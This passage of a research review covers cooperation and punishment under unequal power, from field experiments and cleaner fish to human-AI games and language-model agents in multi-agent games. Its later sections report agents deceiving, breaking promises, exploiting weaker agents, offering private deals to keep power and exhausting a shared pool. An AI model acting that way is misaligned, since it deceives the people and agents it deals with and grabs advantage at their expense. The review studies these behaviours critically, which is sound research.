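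Grossman also found that, outside the game, farmers who saw their association's managers as legitimate cooperated more with the association, as did farmers who had been more cooperative in the game. These are only correlations. Managers may seem legitimate because members cooperate and the association therefore gets good prices. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) reach a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, but they use the same experiment, combined with data on 1,541 farmers, so this is not independent confirmation.

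### Leaders who hold real office

The Ugandan monitors held their power for a few rounds, but the leaders of forest-user groups in Ethiopia whom Michael Kosfeld and Devesh Rustagi studied had held theirs for much longer. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (2015), each leader watched members of their group play a cooperation game and decided whom to fine. The leaders faced the same situation but punished very differently. Some used fines to promote equal contributions and a high total, while others fined people with little regard for what they had contributed. Forests were in better condition where the leader punished in the first way, and in worse condition where the leader punished indiscriminately.

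A leader whose members often cheat has more reason to punish, so a large number of fines in the forest could be a result of poor cooperation. The game avoids this problem because every leader responded to the same choices. But the experimenters could not assign leaders to forests at random. A group that already cooperates well may pick a fair-minded leader, and a leader may become harsh after years with a difficult group. The study links the style of punishment to the state of the forest but does not show that one caused the other.

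The differences between these leaders fit Fischer and colleagues' view that a group with one punisher depends heavily on who gets the job. Leaders' incentives also matter. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which fines from leaders raised cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee for the role, but not when they profited from the punishment. The review explains this by suggesting that people respond better to a punisher who seems impartial. Yet many small-scale societies let whoever detects a cheat keep part of the fine, which encourages people to keep watch but also gives others reason to doubt that the fine was deserved.

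Another Liberian study, *Elections and Collective Action*, questions how far the results on elections apply. It notes that laboratory experiments put people in unfamiliar settings, where an unelected leader has no established customs to draw on. In most field experiments, elections have come with new institutions that exist alongside the traditional ones. Chiefs, however, may already have authority from custom, which an election could weaken. In the Liberian communities, electing clan chiefs instead of choosing them by the customary procedure reduced contributions to public goods and increased contentious collective action. The study relies on a break in how clans chose chiefs after the civil wars, so its findings depend on the assumption that clans with and without elections were otherwise comparable.

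The randomly chosen monitors in Uganda had no authority from either election or custom. Comparing them with elected monitors may therefore show a much larger benefit from elections than a comparison with chiefs whom people already accept.

### Villagers who can all fine each other

In southern Namibia, local associations have to collect fees to maintain the water supply but cannot legally make anyone pay. Prediger (2011), in *How does income inequality affect cooperation and punishment in public good settings?*, tested whether the water users could enforce cooperation themselves. He divided 120 people from 11 villages into 30 groups of four, and each group played six rounds of a public-goods game without punishment and then six with it.

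In half of the groups, everyone received 30 tokens a round. In the others, two members received 20 and two received 40. Each token in the pot paid 0.5 to every member. Every player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member, but spending 10 tokens on fines used up half of a poor member's income for the round and only a quarter of a rich member's.

Punishment did not increase contributions, which fell from 47% to 44% of what members had in the equal groups and from 56% to 55% in the unequal ones. Only 14 of the 30 groups contributed more once they could punish. Average earnings over six rounds fell from 271 tokens to 214. Members would have earned 180 on average if nobody had contributed and 360 if everyone had contributed everything, so groups achieved about half of the possible gain without punishment and about a fifth with it. Nearly all of the loss came from fines and the fees paid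 to impose them. In 29 of 720 cases, a player finished the round below zero tokens.

The poorer members punished as often and as heavily as the richer ones, although it cost them a larger share of their income. They also contributed a larger share of their tokens, 59.5% compared with 51.5%. Full cooperation would have tripled a poor member's income but raised a rich member's by only half, so the poor had more reason to try to start it.

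In Namibia, players who were fined tended to fine others in return. They learned how many punishment points they had received but not who had sent them, so they had to guess whom to punish. Hiding the punisher's identity is supposed to make retaliation impossible in the laboratory, but here it seems only to have made retaliation less accurate.

Players also often fined people who had contributed a lot, especially in the equal groups. Earlier research across several countries had found that peer punishment failed where such fines were frequent. Prediger could not confirm that these fines explained the failure in Namibia, because their number in one round did not predict the group's contributions in the next. Prediger suggests that these villagers do not accept fines from their peers as a way to enforce a rule.

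Every group played the punishment rounds last, which weakens the main finding. Contributions were already falling in the first six rounds, most clearly in the equal groups, and might have fallen further without punishment. No group played all 12 rounds without punishment, so this can't be checked. But the money lost to fines is not in doubt.

The comparison between equal and unequal groups is randomized, but Prediger's basic tests overstate its certainty because they treat each round of each group as a separate observation, even though the same four people made all the decisions. In a model that allows for this, the difference is about 10 percentage points in the rounds with punishment, with a standard error of 8, so it could be due to chance. Unequal incomes at least did not visibly harm cooperation.

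The experiments in Uganda and Namibia do not establish that villagers accept fines from one recognized monitor but not from each other, although the results fit that pattern. Neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly, and the two differed in much else, including the country and the kind of organization.

### Larger males and smaller females

The clearest evidence that punishment works best when the strong punish the weak comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, called clients, but prefer the clients' mucus. When two cleaners feed together and one eats mucus, the client tends to leave and both lose the meal. *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary) tested eight pairs with plastic plates that held fish flakes and tastier prawn, and the plate was removed as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females that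 had cost them the plate. When the plate came back a minute later, the chased females were less likely to eat prawn again, and the males got more food. Neither change occurred when a partition prevented the chase, which is good evidence that the chase caused both, though the sample was very small. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2012) paired 24 females with their usual partner and with a stranger. The strangers were more aggressive, and the females cooperated more with them. But a chase had no detectable effect half an hour or more later, so a male may have to keep punishing. He may also have to keep watching, since *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* found that females in 12 pairs ate an average of 4.5 flakes when the male could see them and 3.6 when he could not. The females never hit back, unlike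 some of the weak players in the experiments by Bone and colleagues.

### Divorce without permission

Before the 1970s, an American who wanted a divorce typically needed either the other spouse's consent or proof that the spouse was at fault. California abolished this requirement with a law signed in 1969, and many states followed, according to NBER's *Divorce Laws and Family Violence*. Either spouse could insist on continuing the marriage under the old law, but under the new one, known as unilateral divorce, it continued only if both wanted it to. Two of the rules in Hauk and Nagel's experiment differ in a similar way.

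The law gave husbands and wives the same right, but it was worth most to a spouse who badly wanted to leave and could not get the other's consent. An abused wife could now credibly threaten to leave. Violence might therefore fall because more of the violent marriages would end, and because some husbands would stop being violent to keep their marriages.

States changed their divorce laws in different years, so Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), could compare changes in states that had adopted unilateral divorce with changes over the same period in states that had not. This comparison removes the effects of nationwide trends and of permanent differences between states.

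Stevenson and Wolfers found that female suicide fell by 8–16% after the reforms. Domestic violence against both men and women fell by roughly 30%, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10%. In the 2003 working paper, they called the evidence on murdered women only suggestive, and they found no significant change in suicide among men or in the number of men murdered.

The estimated effect of the law includes the effects of anything else that changed in the reforming states at about the same time, such as better help for victims of abuse. The method also cannot easily separate a fall in violence caused by better behaviour from one caused by the most violent couples divorcing, which would make violence less common among those who remain married even if nobody's behaviour improved. The result is therefore stronger evidence that easier exit protected people than that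 the threat of exit made their partners behave better.

Later work has questioned the size of the effect and how widely it applies. Andrew Goodman-Bacon reanalyzed the suicide results in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021). When states reform in different years, the standard calculation uses some early reformers as a comparison group for later ones. If a reform's effect builds over time, suicide is still falling in the early states, which makes the later reforms look less effective than they were. This flaw made the estimated benefit too small.

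Evidence from Mexico is harder to reconcile with the American results. In *Divorce laws and intimate partner violence* (2021), Aixa García-Ramos compared Mexican states that introduced unilateral divorce at different times and found that violence against women increased after the change. A husband who can no longer refuse a divorce may use violence to prevent one. A wife with little money of her own may also be unable to leave even when the law allows it, in which case the legal right doesn't improve her outside option.

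None of this research measures cooperation as the games do. In Barcelona, requiring both partners to agree reduced defection, but it reduced cooperation even more because so many people stopped playing. The American studies found that harm fell, but they do not count whatever couples lost when marriages that might have recovered ended.

### Workers who can change employers

Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates used to depend on one employer for their right to stay in the country. When a contract expired, a worker who wanted to join another firm generally needed the old employer's written permission. Without it, the main alternative to renewing was to go home. From January 2011, workers could change employers when a contract ended without that permission.

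Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang studied the reform in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016). Monopsony is an employer's power to hold down pay because workers have few other places to go. The economists compared migrants whose contracts expired after the change with those whose contracts expired before it. Workers had signed these contracts years earlier, so the expiry date had little to do with their skill or ambition, which makes the comparison good evidence of the effect of a better outside option.

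Workers who could change employers earned roughly 10% more after their contracts expired. They became more likely to move to another firm, but also more likely to stay with their existing employer, because far fewer left the country.

A worker can gain from a better alternative without taking it. Suppose a worker is worth $500 a month to any firm in the Emirates and could earn the equivalent of $250 at home. If going home is the only alternative, the employer can keep the worker for slightly more than $250. If another local firm would pay $350, the employer has to offer about that much. The worker stays in both cases, but the firm pays about $100 a month more in the second.

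The effect of the Emirati reform closely matches the laboratory results. Hilbe and colleagues' double players took a larger share when single players could lose their place and earn nothing. The reform instead raised what workers, the weaker side, could get elsewhere, and their share rose. It did not cause the breakdown that theory predicts when one partner has a tempting alternative. Firms could raise pay to keep their workers, much as employers did in the laboratory when workers were scarce.

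But the study measured pay and movement between jobs, not how hard anyone worked. It shows how an outside option changes the way workers and firms divide the gains, but it does not show whether they cooperated more or less as a result.

Some workers lost from the reform, because firms hired fewer new migrants and paid them less. In the example, a firm would now make $150 a month instead of $250 from a worker whose contract had expired, so it had less reason to recruit from abroad. New recruits were still tied to their employer until their first contract ended, so they could not yet use the right that had raised other workers' pay. In most of the laboratory games, the experimenter gave every player a partner, so nobody could lose by not being hired.

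## How do people treat AI partners, and does the power to punish change it?

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, mainly because they feel freer to take advantage of it. Psychologists call this gap the machine penalty. Being able to fine the partner increases cooperation with supposed machines about as much as with people, so the gap remains. It disappeared in one experiment where players could both fine and reward each other, and people who could talk to an AI before playing cooperated with it at least as much as with a person. But most of these experiments gave the AI no more power than the human.

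### Where the machine penalty comes from

People might cooperate less with a machine because of how it plays or because they know it is a machine. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, tested these explanations separately by having 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds. About half played against a person and half against a learning program that rewarded cooperation, forgave lapses and punished long runs of defection. The experimenters told some players the truth about their partner and lied to the others.

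People cooperated slightly more with the program (46%) than with a person (41%). But believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the program's advantage. This drop was not clear in the first round but appeared in the second, when people cooperated less with a supposed program than with a supposed person who had just made the same move. The experimenters told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the program as a human, but this made no difference.

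In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used games played only once to test whether people expect machines to cheat or are just less bothered about cheating them. In the trust game, the first player can stop at 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses either 70 each or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first player.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
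|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (defecting pays only if the other cooperates) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt (defecting on a cooperator costs you points) | 86% | 80% |

People trusted the AI as much as they trusted a person, but were less than half as likely to return the AI's cooperation as a person's. The second player already knew that the AI had cooperated, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperator brought no advantage, the gap between human and AI partners was small enough to be chance. People also reported guilt about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes this as an unequal obligation, in which people expect a machine to cooperate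 but feel less bound to cooperate in return.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found the machine penalty in the United States but not in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*).

### When people can talk to the AI

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Of these, 180 knew they were playing with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points that round, and if both defected, each earned 17. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, for an expected length of five rounds. Everyone played seven games, and the model began each one with no memory of the others.

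| Share of people's choices that were cooperative | AI, no chat | AI, chat before each game | AI, chat before each round | Person, chat before each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| First round of each game | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Last three games | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos think this is because GPT-5.2 caused few breakdowns in cooperation for later conversations to repair. It opened by cooperating in roughly 90% or more of games, and rarely defected first.

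Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human was almost always the first to defect. A statistical model of strategies classified 40% of people as constant defectors. This looks like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found, but GPT-5.2 nearly always answered defection with defection, so a constant defector could expect only 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points over five rounds, compared with 150 for steady cooperation.

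Chat may have worked by letting people learn what sort of partner they had. In pre-game chat, GPT-5.2 committed to a course of action 98% of the time and threatened to punish defection 96% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the promises from that of the threats. However, people who talked to each other made no threats and still cooperated 76% of the time, so threats do not seem essential.

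When they could chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person, so there was no machine penalty in the overall figures. The experiment can't show whether chat removed a penalty, because no one played against a person without chat. GPT-5.2 also cooperated more reliably than most people do, which may have offset a remaining reluctance to cooperate with machines, as the program's good behavior did in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment.

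Location may also have affected the results. People who chatted with the AI played at Lancaster, while those who played without chat or against a person played at Birmingham. A difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points, but it could easily contribute to the 8-point gap between AI and human partners, which was already borderline and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

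Chat helps some AI partners less than this. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China each play ten prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. Before each game, both players sent two messages. The AI agents ran on GPT-4, with instructions to be selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair agent considered both players' interests but gave slightly more weight to its own.

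When students knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and less with cooperative agents, which almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Fair agents occasionally broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these agents seemed more like people because their cooperation was conditional.

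People can safely exploit an agent that always cooperates, especially if they will never meet it again. Exploiting GPT-5.2 was risky because it could defect in the next round. But the ability to retaliate does not remove the machine penalty by itself. The program in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, which could not tell its partners what it was going to do, also punished persistent defectors and still faced the penalty.

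### Whose threats were empty?

Anwar and Georgalos report that people and GPT-5.2, counted together, kept their promises to cooperate in 94–98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only 50%. The model made nearly all of the threats, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how often people carry out theirs. A low rate among people would matter a great deal for the experiments on unequal power, because a strong player has little advantage if most of their threats are bluffs.

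In the version with chat before every round, the published percentages imply about 544 threats by GPT-5.2 and 14 by people. The 50% figure comes from the 108 threats that players made just after their partner had defected, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of them. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 also made most of the promises to cooperate if the partner did.

The 50% figure may be too harsh, even for the model. After a defection, a player might offer to cooperate now and threaten to punish the next one. If the player then cooperates, the analysis counts the threat as unfulfilled, although the player did what they said.

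The experiment shows that people seldom make threats in this kind of game. They threatened the AI in 11% of conversations before a game and in 2% when they could chat before every round. When two people talked, those who made a commitment cooperated 85% of the time in the next round, and those who did not cooperated 78% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues had people classify the messages and found that students often agreed to cooperate but then defected, and did so more often against AI agents than against each other.

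Bone and colleagues' experiments with fines are better evidence of whether people will punish. But the players could not announce threats beforehand, so the experiments do not show how often people carry out their threats.

### Fining and rewarding supposed machines

In the games with AI partners described so far, players could punish only by refusing to cooperate. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) added fines and rewards to a public-goods game in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. They put 1,988 people in the United States into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each member had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member.

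Some participants knew that the other three members of their group were people. Others believed that all three were computer programs. Every group in fact consisted only of people, so a machine's odd or clumsy play can't explain any difference between the two sets of participants.

Depending on the version, members could pay 4 tokens to take 12 away from another member, to give another member 12, or to do either. All members had the same power. The gap in the table is how much less people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

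| What members could do | Gap in tokens (95% interval) | Share of chances to reward that people used: human partners / supposed machines | Share of chances to fine that people used: human partners / supposed machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they saw only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 | – | – |
| Nothing, but they saw each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 | – | – |
| Fine | 1.0 to 4.2 | – | 2% / 4% |
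| Reward | 2.2 to 5.9 | 73% / 47% | – |
| Fine or reward | −1.5 to 2.3 | 46% / 31% | 3% / 4% |

The option to fine raised contributions whatever people believed about their partners, so the machine penalty remained. People rarely fined each other. In a typical group whose members believed they were all human, they imposed about five fines in 240 opportunities, so the threat of a fine must have caused most of the increase. Makovi and colleagues thought punishment might work better with supposed machines, partly because people might resent a fine less if they thought it came from a machine. Fines were too rare to show whether they do.

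Rewards alone didn't close the gap either. People who had received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to see whether they could get the same rewards for less. With human partners, people kept their contributions steady. When fines were also possible, people stopped testing the supposed machines, and the gap disappeared. Makovi and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the data and describe it as exploratory.

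The disappearance of the gap is also less certain than it looks. Judging by the published intervals, the gap was clearly smaller with both tools than with rewards alone, but its difference from the gap with fines alone could be due to chance. Compared with having just one tool, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought their partners were machines and lowered them by 1.0 among those who thought their partners were human. The second change could be due to chance, but if it is real, about a third of the narrowing came from people cooperating less with partners they thought were human. The experimenters also recruited people for different versions on different days, which is a weaker method than assigning them at random from the same pool.

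### One machine among several people

Labeling a player as an AI may matter less when other people are in the group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one program in each group for a ten-round public-goods game. They told some groups that the fourth member was an AI and others that it was human. The program gave all of its 100 tokens every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Members saw only the group's total contribution.

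The 236 participants gave almost the same amount under either label. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens out of 100, with a 90% interval from about 4 tokens less to 3 tokens more for groups with a supposed AI. Contributions depended more on what participants and the rest of their group had given in the previous round. The analysis treats the three people in a group as independent, although they were responding to each other, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the interval suggests.

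The program's strategy also made no clear difference. People gave about as much when it contributed everything as when it contributed nothing. Since they barely reacted to the program's behavior, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to its label.

The presence of other people seems to be the better explanation for why the label had no effect, since someone who withholds money from a group with one machine in it also withholds it from the people. Mutzner and colleagues consider this explanation, but they also suggest that the label had no effect because members saw only totals and could not tell what the AI had done. Members also saw only totals in one version of Makovi and colleagues' game, yet those who thought all their partners were machines still gave about 3 tokens less out of 20. In that version, people who believed that only one or two of the other members were machines gave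 as much as people in all-human groups.

### When the AI has the upper hand

None of the studies reviewed here lets an AI partner impose a harsher fine than a paid human can, or gives it a better outside option. None lets people dismiss or replace an AI partner, or lets the AI replace them.

Two designs come close to giving a machine one-sided power. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, a first player who trusted the AI gave it the chance to take everything, and 78% of people took that risk. But they played only once, and they could have avoided the risk by stopping at 30 points each. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, bots could act as punishers in a small artificial society, but the study was about how much trust punishers gain, not whether a weaker human keeps cooperating with a machine that can fine them.

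A person and a machine can have equal power to punish or leave without being equally vulnerable. In Makovi and colleagues' game, a fine of 12 tokens cost a person 6 cents. A program has no use for 6 cents, so a fine can influence it only if someone has built it to respond to losing points. A partner's leaving may not matter to a program either. The participants in *Trust within human-machine collectives* seem to have understood this, since they did not believe that bots wanted money but thought that bots would behave as if they did.

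*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants were considerably more generous toward a machine, and more willing to reciprocate, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. An experiment with unequal fines would therefore need to specify who pays when the AI is fined. If a person or company pays, people may hesitate to punish the AI, and if nobody does, they may fine it freely but with little effect.

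Such an experiment could test whether people resent a fine from a powerful AI or accept it because they see no malice behind it. Bone and colleagues think people resent fines from strong human players. The experiment could also give the human more power than the AI. Some strong players, including many of Hilbe and colleagues' double players, held back from exploiting other people. If that restraint depends on guilt, people may show less restraint when they have power over an AI.

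## How do AI agents behave when one of them holds more power?

Researchers have rarely given an AI agent power over people in these games, but they have given language models power over each other. When one agent could take as much as it liked from a shared pool, the pool usually ran out within a few rounds, although the same models had sustained it when all the agents had equal power. Results varied widely between models, and some depended as much on the prompts as on the inequality.

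### Four agents and a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts Cox, Ostrom and Walker's common-pool game for language models. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can withdraw up to $30 a round, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. As in the human game, an agent earns a third of what it withdraws plus a quarter of what remains in the pool.

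The group can withdraw $60 from a full pool without shrinking it, because the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. If each agent takes $15, each earns $20 a round.

The equal, boss and king versions follow the human ones. The boss and the king both choose last, but the boss has the same $30 limit, while the king can take everything that is left. In a fourth version, the king first announces how much is in the pool and can lie about it. Borah ran each version five times per model.

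| Runs (out of 5) in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Equals | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
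| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For the first six models, which Borah studied in most detail, the average survival rate was 53% lower with a boss than among equals, 77% lower with a king, and 87% lower with a king who could lie. The other five models did much better than these six with a boss, but nearly as badly with a king. GPT-4o's pool always survived under a king, while the newer GPT-5's never did. AI companies have since released stronger models than any of these.

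Five runs per model is a small sample, and the runs may tell us less than five independent ones would. Borah used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so some sets of five runs ended with identical earnings. With more randomness, GPT-4o's pool survived under a king in four runs out of five. The figures for any one model are therefore rough, but chance can't explain the overall drop in the number of runs where the pool survived, from 52 out of 55 among equals to 15 under a king.

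### How a king empties the pool

In the runs with Llama-3.3-70B, each of the three weak agents took $15 in the first round, leaving $75. The king then took $60, leaving $15. The king earned 60/3 + 15/4 = $23.75 and the others $8.75 each.

The $15 doubled to $30. In the second round, the weak agents took $9 each, which left $3, and the pool collapsed. The king earned another 75 cents, for a total of $24.50.

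If the king had taken $15 in the first round, it would have earned $20 and the pool would have refilled. Twelve such rounds would have earned the king $240, which it gave up for an extra $3.75 in the first round.

GPT-4o-mini's kings were worse. In one run, the other players left $78 and the king took $72. In its written reasoning, the king calculated that round's earnings correctly, then described the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount to regenerate.

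The prompts may have contributed to this result. They included the rules, the number of rounds left, the formula for that round's earnings and a statement that the king had a "sovereign right" to take any amount. They contained no instruction to cooperate or to earn as much as possible. The published prompts also did not mention that the pool collapses below $12, so this king may have expected its $6 to become $12. Even so, a pool of $12 is worth far less than a full one. Calling the agents "A" and "D" instead of peasant and king made no clear difference in the two models Borah checked.

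### Fear, restraint and lies

Weak agents also did some of the damage. In the o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 runs, they often wrote that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the full $30 themselves. People in the button game attacked out of a similar fear. With Gemini-3.1-Flash, the weak agents took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, and the pool survived because the king held back.

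The $30 limit on bosses helped the pool last longer. Across the first six models, it lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5's boss took about $30 every round, but its workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total just below $60. At those amounts, the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. Cooperation survived and the strong player took more of the gains, as in many of the human experiments.

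The kings played by GPT-4o took roughly $20 a round until the last round, when they took about $75. In their reasoning for that round, they wrote that there was no longer any future to protect, so their earlier restraint seems to have depended on having more rounds to play.

Kings who could lie about the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. They had read in their prompt that the number did not need to be true, which is close to being invited to lie. Lying raised the king's average take from 56% to 65% of what the others had left, but it did not clearly shorten the time the pool lasted.

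In the first round, kings played by GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini all took less than the roughly $48 that human kings withdrew, although o4-mini's kings had only about $39 to take from. Llama-3.3-70B's kings took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones because they took $17.40 and people took $18.16, but the human figure counts only what kings took beyond the first $30. People also played only once and had no reason to hold back for the sake of later rounds, so the comparison does not show that the four models that took less would do so under the same conditions.

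### When agents can fine each other

Language models can also respond to fines quite differently from people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a standard ten-round public-goods game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the four agents had 20 tokens a round and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another.

In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. In the AI models, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models at three of the six sizes fined high contributors more than low contributors, while the largest model fined low contributors more.

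The agents also hardly retaliated. The fines an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the fines it imposed in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. But the published prompt for imposing fines shows only what each member contributed in the current round, so an agent may not have known it had been fined. The published examples of the contribution prompt list past contributions and earnings but no fines. If the agents saw nothing more, they could have noticed a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings, which might also be why fines did not raise contributions. Teo adds that the software recorded any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish.

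Other models do respond to punishment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests of Avalon-M1-Mini, a model rewarded in training for what a group achieves together. Throughout training, it contributed 94–97% of what it had when agents could punish. Without punishment, it contributed 81% at one point, 31% fifty training steps later and 50–53% at the end. In a simulation in *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions without punishment fell from 46% to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, although the agents imposed fines only early on. Final contributions were higher with punishment in every repeated run.

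These differences matter because researchers increasingly use language models as cheap stand-ins for human participants. A researcher who tested fines on Qwen 2.5 would conclude that fines do not work, while one who used Avalon-M1-Mini would conclude that they work almost perfectly.

The comparison without punishment can also mislead. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while Qwen 2.5's contributions stayed flat or rose on average at every model size.

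Four copies of one model also lack the variety of a human group and are closer to one kind of player repeated four times. In many of the human experiments, the outcome depended on who held the power. The sole punishers in Bonn, for example, most often gave either everything or nothing. Teo found that adding randomness spread the answers around a single typical choice but did not produce different types of player. Pooling agents with different settings brought the spread closer to that of people, but a similar spread does not mean that the agents reach their decisions as people do.

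### One agent in charge

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group of five, the manager, sole power to fine or reward the others in a public-goods game. Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one. Qwen Plus's cooperation rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but it continued to break promises.

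The manager probably contributed little to this. In that comparison, only agents in the groups with a manager could talk. In a separate test, talking without a manager raised cooperation to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

The comparison is fairer in their mixed-model groups, because all of those agents could talk. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the group that did not. A manager seems to have helped mainly when the group contained a persistent free-rider.

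Groups in which every agent ran the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 8.3% of theirs. This might reflect entrenched power, but groups that cooperate well also have little reason to change managers. When the job came with a salary, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 began offering private deals to win or keep it.

AI models that take power about equally often can still differ in how they use it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) compares two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, in identical situations where an agent could volunteer to take charge of others. Luna volunteered 97% of the time and Sol 99%, but the two models agreed on whether to exploit the agents under them in only 66% of cases. Sol exploited them more often, while Luna targeted more of them at once when it did.

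### Exploitation without extra power

An agent can also lose out to others that have no more power than it does. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner earns $3 if all order cheap dishes and $2 if all order expensive ones, but a diner who orders the only expensive dish earns $6.80. Before ordering, each agent says what it will order, but it can then order something else.

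A single Llama-4-Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round, while each of the others earned $2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned $0.02 and the others earned $2.62 each. We would expect these averages if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% of the time with Claude.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. But when Llama agents played only with each other, they nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Llama agents may just have been more inclined to order cheap dishes than the other models.

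The same model can be exploited in one group or game and come out ahead in another. Being in the majority did not protect four Llama agents grouped with a lone Claude agent, which earned $5.99, about $4 more than each of them. But two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more than their partners, and in a game about avoiding a crowded bar, a lone Llama agent did better than the majority.

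### An advantage that ends cooperation

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied what happens when one agent gains more than another from the same action. In one of their games, two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro each choose a quantity x. An agent to whom each unit is worth b earns

x × (b − total quantity).

If b is 15 for both, two selfish agents choose 5 each and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, they earn 28.1. The agents made that cut within five rounds, without talking to each other.

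Yao and colleagues then gave the agents unequal values of b. While the gap was small, the agents still behaved alike. Once it was large enough, each suddenly switched to doing what was best for itself. The researchers do not report how large the gap was when this happened.

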